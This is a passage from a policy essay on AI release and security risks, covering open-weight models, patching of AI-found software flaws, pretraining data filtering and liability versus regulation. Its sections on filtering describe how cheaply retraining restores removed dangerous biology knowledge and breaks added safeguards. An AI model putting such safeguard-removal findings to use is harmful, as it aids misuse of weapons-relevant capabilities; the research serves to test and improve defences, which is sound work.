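Hugging Face's experience in July supports the letter, because an open-weight model helped the company when closed ones refused. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes such systems could stop many more attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The Firefox result supports him, at least for the period between a fix and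 an update, because Mozilla had already written the fix and a better model would not have made users install it sooner.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The letter's case for openness doesn't apply well to theft. Defenders benefit from open release because they can all use and study the model. They get no such benefit if a thief keeps the weights secret. Even if the thief posts the weights online, a hospital's lawyers probably wouldn't let its security team install a stolen model.

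### What developers can do before release

UK AISI's researchers think that filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the model are especially important precautions for open-weight models. They describe their ratings as best guesses.

Filtering removes material on dangerous subjects from a model's training data, so that the model learns little about them. This also offers some protection if a closed model leaks, because a thief can't extract knowledge that the weights never contained. UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting attempts to retrain a model for harmful use as safeguards added after training. Filtering did not make the model significantly worse at other things.

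Results elsewhere are less consistent. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents. They cite another study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can remove a model's ability to attack computers without making it worse at defending them, since both use much of the same knowledge.

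In a full-access audit, testers receive the weights and can modify the model, as a thief could. If they test only the finished product, they may see it refuse a dangerous request and miss what it could do once modified. UK AISI wants developers to use these audits to decide whether to publish the weights.

Developers can also offer a model through a hosted service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way, publishing the weights 11 days after the hosted launch. The delay gave British and American officials time to test the model and publish NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before the weights became available. If they had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

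## Which leaks of dangerous knowledge can be countered?

Stolen weights worry governments mainly because of what the model knows and can do. Knowledge can also leak without the weights, for example through a chatbot's answer, a research paper or a bug report. Such leaks can create an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help somebody cause it. He counts the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as a data hazard. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to a dangerous fact, even one that is already public.

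Nobody can make readers forget what they have learned, but defenders may be able to make the knowledge useless. A burglar who hears that a shop's back door doesn't lock can use this only until the owner mends the lock. Whether a leak can be countered therefore depends mainly on whether defenders can remove the weakness before somebody exploits it.

### How defenders repair a software flaw

Software is the more hopeful case, because the weakness is usually a mistake in code that its maintainers can correct. The repair has four steps:

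1. **Discovery.** A researcher finds the flaw and checks that it is real.
2. **Private report.** The researcher tells the maintainers and nobody else.
3. **Patch.** The maintainers write a correction and release it.
4. **Installation.** Everyone who runs the software updates their own copy.

By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it. If a patch comes out sooner, they publish about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. Before publication, an attacker may still find the flaw independently or work it out from the patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

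Once the details are public, a computer that still has the flaw is exposed for roughly

*days to install the patch − days to build an attack*

or not at all if the patch arrives first. Recent figures for both terms are discouraging. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. On average, exploitation began three days after disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. In 34 of the 43 cases, the attacker needed neither a password nor a mistake by a user.

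Organisations take much longer to install patches. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use. If attackers began exploiting a flaw after three days, an organisation that took 87 days to fix it would be exposed for 84 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a shorter median of 43 days, up from 32 the year before, but reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known-exploited flaws on a US government list.

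These figures come from different samples, and the three-day average covers only flaws that attackers used. Most flaws are less urgent. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a study for Microsoft, found that attacks concentrate on a small subset. An organisation could therefore cope with a large backlog by fixing the dangerous flaws first, but in the Moody's figures organisations fix these less than three weeks sooner than flaws with no known attacks, which take a median of 107 days to fix.

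Moody's data, from February 2026, and Verizon's data both predate the recent surge in AI bug-finding. AI has so far changed bug discovery more than attacks. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek told Pogorelec's publication that an explosion of AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized", and only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked described attackers using AI.

### Giving defenders a head start

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair their products before attackers had a similar model. In June it announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations from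 over 15 countries.

Anthropic's May 2026 update *Project Glasswing* explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The restriction could only delay misuse, because other developers would soon catch up.

Later models help show how much time this gained. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, nine weeks after the announcement. In July, British and American officials ran the first strong test of an unrestricted rival, Moonshot's Kimi K3, before its weights became public. It completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. By late May, Mythos Preview had already become the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated attacks.

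Kimi K3 was much weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. NIST reports that it did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. Defenders had therefore kept much of their lead 16 weeks after the announcement, at least over anyone relying on openly available models. These tests can't show whether a government or criminal group has a better private model.

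### How patching kept up

After a month, Glasswing's partners had used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed the ones it found in Firefox, but Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total.

Information is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects and publishes a running count.

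| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. The true backlog may be smaller, since Anthropic (2026) sent 3,225 of the reports without independent checks and warns that they may include false alarms. But a flaw counts as patched once the software's maintainers release a correction, even if users have not installed it.

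Flaws can be fixed only as fast as people can review and patch them. Outside security firms have to reproduce each flaw and judge its severity before Anthropic reports it, and by November they had reviewed only about one in six. A serious flaw then takes two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

In October Anthropic released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves some of the work onto people who were already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, he received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

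That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. One project may be unrepresentative, and the definitions also differ. Anthropic counts a finding as real if its reviewers confirm it, even when somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

### Did the restricted release make software safer?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK AISI results suggest that Mythos was better at a different skill, carrying out attacks.

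Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is hard to avoid, since publishing them would help attackers. As a partial solution, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes, which are codes computed from the text of each finding. A hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a finding is serious.

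VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. The reason for the gap is unclear, but most reported flaws remain unpatched on either count. VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with just 442 of the 93,450 flaws added to the main public catalogue this year, and found that attackers had used only two of those 442.

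The low number of attacks is weak evidence of failure. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, but a successful programme of private reporting would also lead to few attacks. The count of 442 is also a poor measure of the flaws that companies found in their own products. Epoch AI (2026) looked at 21 major software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. Before the Mythos announcement, they had never published more than about 490 serious flaws in a month, but they published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI cautions that people may have been looking harder as well as using better tools.

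One of VulnCheck's figures suggests that delay is dangerous. Between September and November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but if friendly researchers can rediscover a flaw in a few months, attackers probably can too.

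The head start seems to have been worthwhile for companies that could repair and update their own products. Using the generally available Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. For everyone else, the head start mostly moved the delay from finding flaws to fixing them.

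### Why biology has no patch

A software company can write one correction and copy it to a million computers, but there is nothing comparable for a disease. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and in December British regulators authorised the first vaccine to pass a large trial. Even this exceptionally fast effort took almost eleven months before mass vaccination could begin. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and people had to agree to take them.

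Making a biological weapon is slow and difficult, so an attacker may need months too. But while the defender of a vulnerable program knows which flaw to fix, public health officials may not know which pathogen to prepare for until people fall ill, and by then the attacker has already made the weapon. A vaccine also can't restore the health of people who were infected before it arrived.

Chemical weapons leave even less time to respond after an attack. Antidotes exist for some poisons, but hospitals must already have them in stock and give them quickly. A treatment invented after the attack would come too late for the first victims.

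Defenders can counter some leaks by making the knowledge harder to use. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Suppliers of certain chemicals do something similar. Someone who has learned a dangerous recipe may then be unable to buy what it requires. This form of containment works even if nobody knows who saw the leak. It fails if the person finds a supplier that doesn't check, already works in a well-equipped laboratory, or orders something the list doesn't cover.

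Other precautions work against many diseases. Better ventilation, stocks of good masks and early-warning testing would limit an outbreak whether it came from leaked knowledge, an accident or nature. They have to be in place beforehand, so they are closer to prevention than to recovery.

### When a leak adds little

A leak of dangerous knowledge may do little harm if the information is already in a library, because another copy gives an attacker almost nothing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Deep Ignorance* that if an AI model can find a dangerous fact by searching the web, so can the person using it.

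Someone who learns a dangerous fact may also be unable to act on it. Laboratory work depends on equipment, materials and practical skill, which usually takes years of training. A list of steps may leave out the small adjustments that make an experiment work, and a beginner may not notice what has gone wrong.

If dangerous information is already public, that is a good reason to worry less about a leaked document. It is a weaker reason to worry less about an AI model, because a model can also answer questions, collect scattered facts, explain them to a beginner and suggest why an attempt failed. In 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons.

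### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

If nobody can counter the knowledge after it spreads, the developer can try to keep the model from learning it. Filtering the training data is more promising than unlearning, which mostly hides knowledge already in the model.

*Deep Ignorance* is the study behind UK AISI's finding that filtering training data resists tampering better than safeguards added later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and compared one trained on unfiltered text with others trained on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

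Their filter works in two stages. First, software searches each document for terms common in a collection of 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the training documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass at once. A small AI classifier then reads the rest and estimates whether each contains worrying material or just uses the same words. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

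The researchers tested the models with questions on harmless biology that is related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on other subjects stayed about the same.

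The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing biology, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly broke the safeguards the researchers had added to other models after training.

Filtering was much less effective when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when attackers both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised their test scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the subject.

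### How much does it cost to undo a filter?

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that one such attack of ten thousand steps would cost about $50 in rented computing. This assumes that the attacker has the skill and already has suitable text, which may be the harder part.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, studied specialised models that learn patterns in proteins. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some already leave data on viruses out of training as a precaution. The team trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the bigger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost intact. But retraining on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance,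 and this cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

These tests measure skill at scientific tasks, not the ability to cause harm, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The resources needed to undo the filter rose with the size of the model, so they might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. The results also suggest that restricting access to the most sensitive data could help, because the models needed data on a particular group of viruses to become good at predicting it. This would only work for data that is not already public, and most of the data in this study was public.

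Newer methods try to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during training, applied the reversed training step used in simple unlearning to that text. At one billion weights, the model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model whose data had only been filtered. If the same ratio applied to the $50 attack, the cost would rise to about $1,000. That might discourage a curious amateur, but hardly an organised group. It is also unclear whether a method tested on medicine in a small model would work as well on dangerous biology in a large one.

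Filters can remove too much as well as too little. If a long medical article contains one worrying paragraph, deleting the whole article loses the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual words or parts of words instead. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed their public statements in 2025, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

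Developers may be able to withhold dangerous knowledge from the public while still giving trusted users access to it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates this knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can then remove from the public version. A company that hosts a filtered model could also give approved scientists access to a separate database containing the knowledge. As with Mythos Preview, the protection would then depend on choosing the right users and on none of them leaking what they receive.

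### Four questions to ask about a leak

These cases suggest that how serious a leak is depends on whether the information is new, whether it is enough to act on, whether anyone can deploy a defence, and how soon that defence would reach the people at risk. The table compares four imagined leaks on these points.

| Leak | New? | Sufficient to act on? | Defence | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot summarises a biology textbook | No | Rarely | Existing public health measures | Already in place |
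| A researcher posts details of an unpatched browser flaw | Yes | Yes, for a skilled attacker | A patch | Often weeks to write, then weeks or months to install |
| The same happens with an old medical device whose maker has closed | Yes | Yes, for a skilled attacker | Disconnect or replace the device | Hours to disconnect, perhaps years to replace |
| A model reveals a workable new way to make a pathogen more dangerous | Yes | Possibly, for a trained person with a laboratory | Screening of orders, and later a vaccine | Screening may need an update, and a vaccine takes months or years |

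A leak needs little response if it is neither new nor usable. If it is both new and usable, the available defences matter most. The browser and the medical device have similar flaws, but the hospital may not be able to disconnect the device without harming patients who depend on it. In the pathogen case, waiting to see whether anyone misuses the information would leave defenders less time to act.

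Whether a leak can be countered can change over time and differ between organizations. If only experts can exploit a flaw in January, beginners may be able to exploit it by June with the help of a better model that does the difficult part. A patch that few people have installed may protect a well-run bank but leave a small clinic exposed.

Answering the questions can also spread the information further. Someone who asks ten outside experts whether a finding is dangerous has told ten more people about it, and may have pointed them to something they had overlooked. Maiwald and colleagues recognised that their result might be an information hazard, since it shows how few resources someone needs to undo a filter. They published it because developers need to know that filtering is not enough, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the retraining code.

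## When can recovery stand in for prevention?

A short calculation can help a company with a limited budget decide how much to spend on preventing mistakes and how much on preparing to correct them.

Let *p* be the chance of a mistake and *L* the loss if nobody does anything about it. Let *d* be the chance that somebody catches the mistake in time to act, and *r* the share of the loss they can then recover. The expected loss that remains is

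*pL(1 − dr)*

Suppose an AI service has a 1% chance of a disclosure that would cost its owner $10 million, and the owner has a 90% chance of catching it in time. Without recovery, the expected loss is $100,000. If the owner can recover 80% of the loss from a disclosure it catches, the expected loss falls to $28,000. Halving the chance of disclosure instead would leave an expected loss of $50,000, so recovery is the better choice. If the owner can recover only 5%, as might happen with leaked medical records, the expected loss falls only to $95,500, so halving the chance is far better.

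In general, a preventive measure beats recovery if it prevents a larger share of mistakes than *d × r*. If a company notices only one mistake in ten, even perfect recovery can undo only a tenth of its mistakes.

### Adding the cost of each measure

Suppose stricter review costs $30,000 and halves the chance of a mistake, while a recovery plan, with monitoring and staff on call, costs $20,000. The table adds this spending to the remaining expected loss.

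| What the company buys | Total if it can recover 80% | Total if it can recover 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Stricter review | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Recovery plan | $48,000 | $115,500 |
| Both | $64,000 | $97,750 |

When recovery works well, the plan alone is cheapest. Adding the review would cost $30,000 and save only $14,000, because the company can already repair most of the damage. If the review cost $10,000, the company should buy both. When recovery hardly works, the company would be better off doing nothing than buying the plan.

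### How late detection changes the answer

The recoverable share usually shrinks while a mistake goes unnoticed. Suppose the share starts at 80% and halves every day, and *d* is now the chance of noticing the mistake at all. The expected loss is $28,000 if the company notices immediately, $64,000 after one day, $82,000 after two and $95,500 after four. If noticing takes longer than about half a day, halving the chance of the mistake is the better choice.

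Detecting a leak a day sooner also saves more when the delay is already short. Cutting the delay from two days to one saves $18,000, while cutting it from four days to three saves $4,500.

Real harms rarely shrink this smoothly. Once a thief has finished copying model weights, the company can do little to limit the damage. A leaked password may do no harm for months, until somebody tries it. A company therefore needs to know roughly when it will no longer be able to limit the damage, and it can't learn that from an average detection time.

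### What the average leaves out

The formula gives the same $100,000 for a 1% chance of losing $10 million and for a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion. A company that makes thousands of small mistakes a year can budget for the average. It can't sensibly budget for the second risk that way, because the loss either never happens or bankrupts the company and leaves other people with most of the harm.

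An average also doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent with a 1% chance per year of a mistake costing $10,000. If the mistakes are independent, about ten companies are affected in a typical year, and rarely more than 20, so a small repair firm could serve them all. If every agent runs on the same model and the only risk is a fault in that model, nothing happens in most years, but about once a century all 1,000 agents fail together. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the repair firm can't help most of its customers when they need it.

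Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a version of this for groups of agents built on one model. Adding more agents averages out their separate faults but does not reduce the risk from a fault they all share. They work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary.

Estimating all four quantities also requires data. A bank can use its records of mistaken payments, but it has no comparable records for what Kolt (2024) calls algorithmic black swans, rare and very damaging events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. One of his examples is a drug-discovery tool repurposed to design chemical weapons.

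### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

A company deciding what to spend will tend to count only its own losses, while a government should count everyone's. Liability can help bring the two closer, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes liability for AI companies as an alternative to both severe restrictions and leaving developers alone.

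The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that a journal published in 1984, identified four considerations that decide whether liability or safety regulation works better:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, liability lets them choose their own precautions. If the regulator knows more, regulation has the advantage.
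- **Ability to pay.** Liability gives too little incentive when the harm could exceed what the company owns.
- **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** It also gives too little when victims may never find out who harmed them, or can't prove it.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with harm that has happened, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

The second point matters a great deal for AI. For example, a company with $50 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm creates an expected harm of $100 million. But the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $500,000, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that took proper care owes nothing and keeps all its assets.

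Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment also call for direct regulation. An agent paying the wrong supplier is an ordinary accident. A model helping someone make a pathogen seems to be a serious hazard, since the harm could be enormous and hard to trace to one developer. But developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to use liability even for the worst risks.

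When the considerations conflict like this, it may be best to use both. In the companion paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell showed that combining the two generally does better than using either alone, because regulators lack the information to get every precaution right, and companies under liability take too few precautions when they may never have to pay in full.

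Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion about negligence under uncertainty, for example about how much care a court will demand. They found that a safety standard can correct the resulting errors, and that it should be less strict than a standard used alone. A regulator could therefore set a modest minimum for AI developers and rely on lawsuits to encourage further precautions. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* extends the case for combining regulation with liability to harms that money can only partly compensate, such as death or serious injury.

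The choice also affects who bears the loss first. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that developers pay for prevention and typically pass the cost on to customers. Under liability, victims suffer the harm and then have to seek compensation, which can be slow, expensive and uncertain. They may recover nothing if they can't afford a lawyer, or if the loss is spread thinly, as when a million people each lose five dollars. Estimates based only on what courts could award in principle would overstate how much these people recover.

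### What it is worth to wait

Precaution has another benefit when a choice is irreversible and people will soon know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land before anyone knew what preserving it would be worth. The OECD defines their idea, *quasi-option value*, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

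The simple version of the model in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) has two periods, and an AI example can follow the same steps. Suppose a developer can publish an AI model's weights now or in a year. Publishing now would bring society $10 million of benefits during the year. After that, there is a 70% chance that the weights bring another $40 million of benefits and a 30% chance that they cause $60 million of harm. Researchers will know which outcome to expect by the end of the year.

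1. **Publish now.** The expected value is 10 + (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 60), or $20 million.
2. **Wait, but ignore what researchers learn.** The developer publishes after a year whatever they find. This is worth $10 million, so publishing now looks better.
3. **Wait, and publish only if the news is good.** The expected value is 0.7 × 40, or $28 million.

Waiting is $8 million better than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value. The quasi-option value is the $18 million difference between the second and third options. The developer should wait if

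*benefit of acting now < chance of bad news × harm avoided*

which here means $10 million against $18 million. If publishing now would bring $25 million in the first year, the developer should go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann emphasise that Arrow and Fisher never argued against all irreversible actions. They treated irreversibility as something that reduces the benefits of acting, which a decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

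The argument changes if people can learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, which strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann doubted that this was common for environmental damage, because scientists can usually study a habitat without building on it. They added that the amount of development needed also matters, since a company that can learn enough from one well does not need to drill fifty.

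AI developers can test in a laboratory whether a model can break into a computer network, but they may need millions of users to find a rare psychological effect. They can learn much about such effects from a hosted release, which they can still withdraw, before deciding whether to publish the weights.

LawAI, the institute behind *Mapping AI Policy*, has announced an essay that applies similar reasoning to governments. The essay argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should accept an "overwhelmingly strong" case for radical efforts to keep options open. But precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that governments and companies may be unable to recover money spent on a policy or specialised equipment. A government that builds an expensive licensing system might therefore also regret not waiting.

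### When recovery cannot replace prevention

If nobody can recover any of the loss, *r* is zero and the expected loss is *pL*, however good detection is. Nagaraj and Lee prove a stricter version of this result. They consider an agent that can do both recoverable and irreversible harm, and a company with three controls:

- review, which detects bad actions;
- reversibility, which undoes them;
- prevention, which makes some actions impossible, for example by denying the agent permission to take them.

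They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, in this instance the worst 1%. A rare disaster that would hardly affect an ordinary average has a large effect on this one. With enough review or reversibility, the company can reduce recoverable harm almost to zero. But without prevention, its expected shortfall can never fall below

*smallest disaster × chance of a disaster ÷ 0.01*

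as long as the chance of a disaster is below 1%. (If it is higher, the minimum is the size of the smallest disaster.) In their example, every disaster costs at least $50,000 and the chance of one is about 0.59%, so the minimum is nearly $30,000. The company will accept no more than $2,500, so no amount of review or reversibility is enough. The cheapest acceptable combination prevents about 99% of the potential disasters, even though prevention costs over three times as much per unit as either of the other controls.

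The proof also relies on some technical assumptions, such as that separate harms add up and that the company considers a limited set of attack scenarios. The crucial assumption is that review can't stop an irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, which is often false. For example, if a manager has to approve every large payment, review can stop a disastrous one.

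Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks some share of disasters, the minimum falls accordingly and review can partly replace prevention. On their figures, review would have to block about 92% of disasters before the minimum fell below $2,500. They invented these figures for illustration and say that anyone applying the result must defend the assumption for each system.

The result is therefore mainly a warning about alarms that go off after the agent has acted. A manager who approves a payment in advance is already preventing mistakes, whatever the company calls the process. A company can also make an irreversible action reversible. If its email system holds every message from an agent for ten minutes, a reviewer has time to stop a mistaken disclosure.

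Nagaraj and Lee also argue that prevention lasts longer. Next year's better attackers can't trick an agent into transferring money if it has no way to do so, but a company that relies on detection has to keep improving it as attackers improve.

### Does easy recovery make people careless?

People may take less care if they think they can undo their mistakes. Li and colleagues, who studied how agents can repair harm, accept that recovery tools could weaken the incentive to build safeguards, and they recommend using these tools alongside prevention.

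Taking less care can be sensible when a company already has a good recovery plan. In the cost table, such a company makes twice as many mistakes without the $30,000 review as with it, but its total costs are lower.

The formula also shows how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of recovery. If the company can recover 80% of the loss from a mistake it catches, the average mistake costs 28% of what it otherwise would, so the company would be worse off only if it made more than three and a half times as many mistakes. If it can recover only 5%, about 5% more mistakes would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore serious mainly when people wrongly believe that recovery works. For example, a developer might train a model on customers' private files, expecting to make it forget them later, even though current unlearning methods often only hide what a model has learned.

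### Recovery for the careful, or for everyone?

One response to carelessness is to let people recover only if they were careful. American courts do this by default with privileged documents, but a non-waiver order can also protect careless parties.

The argument for protecting everyone is that the other rule makes people buy precautions that cost more than they save. If the company in the cost table may use its recovery plan only if it has also paid for the stricter review, it will buy both and face a total of $64,000. The plan alone would have cost it $48,000, so the extra $16,000 is wasted. In practice the waste could be larger, because a company that doesn't know how much care a judge will expect may review even more, and both sides will pay lawyers and experts to argue about it afterwards.

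The answer can change if mistakes also hurt outsiders. Suppose each mistake costs other people $5 million that nobody can recover. The stricter review then saves them an average of $25,000, which is more than the $16,000, so it is worth making the company buy the review. In privilege disputes, the client whose secret gets out suffers much of the lasting damage, so it has a reason to be careful even when it knows it can get the document back. When a developer's chatbot reveals strangers' medical records, more of the damage falls on outsiders.

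But withholding recovery would be a poor way to punish that developer, since the strangers would suffer too. It would make no sense to leave a company's leaked passwords working because the company was careless. A regulator can let everyone repair their mistakes and still fine those who should have prevented them.

### The case for resilience

The disagreement over whether to rely on repair or prevention also exists in AI policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, of which making the models themselves safe is only one part. They consider resilience the most neglected part and argue that it "must become central".

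Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a fuller argument in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. This includes recovery, but also measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software. These measures work whether or not the threat comes from AI.

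They argue that restricting AI is a brittle approach because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls are at least partly enforceable because a weapon requires enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are public. If somebody finds a cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail, leaving society with few other defences. To prevent this, governments might have to control open-weight models, remote access and eventually research itself.

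They also point to earlier attempts at control. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

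Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time.

*Resilience*, by Marchant and Stevens, argues that regulators have struggled to manage new technologies by analysing risks in advance, largely because it is hard to predict which risks are realistic.

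The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws is a problem for this position because it grew even though defenders had a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan partly anticipate this, saying that resilience requires money and cooperation from many institutions and that the US government has done little so far. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) similarly warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. If governments don't pay for resilience, it can't compensate for weaker controls on release.

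### The case for assurance before release

People who want developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it give more weight to irreparable harms. *Mapping AI Policy* quotes Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, who think the essential role of regulation is to prevent harm from unsafe designs and encourage safer ones. The working paper favours combining prevention and response, but describes prevention as more valuable when harm is fast or irreversible. For example, if a fake video released two days before an election changes the result, a correction the following week is too late.

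Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers. He thinks this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan say he leaves the details vague.

Learning from deployment is also open to objection. Society may gain useful knowledge from a failure, but the people it harms usually haven't agreed to take part. If a laboratory test could have revealed the same fault, that harm was unnecessary.

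Because AI risks are hard to predict, advocates of resilience can argue that testers may not know what to look for. Advocates of caution can reply that nobody can promise to repair a harm that nobody can foresee.

Most people on both sides want some testing and some preparation. They differ mainly over what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Someone who wants assurance would hold the model back until the developer has better evidence, while Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting a product because of harm that hasn't happened needs a stronger justification, especially when less restrictive alternatives exist.

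### What delay costs

Waiting has a downside even if the product turns out to be safe. Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

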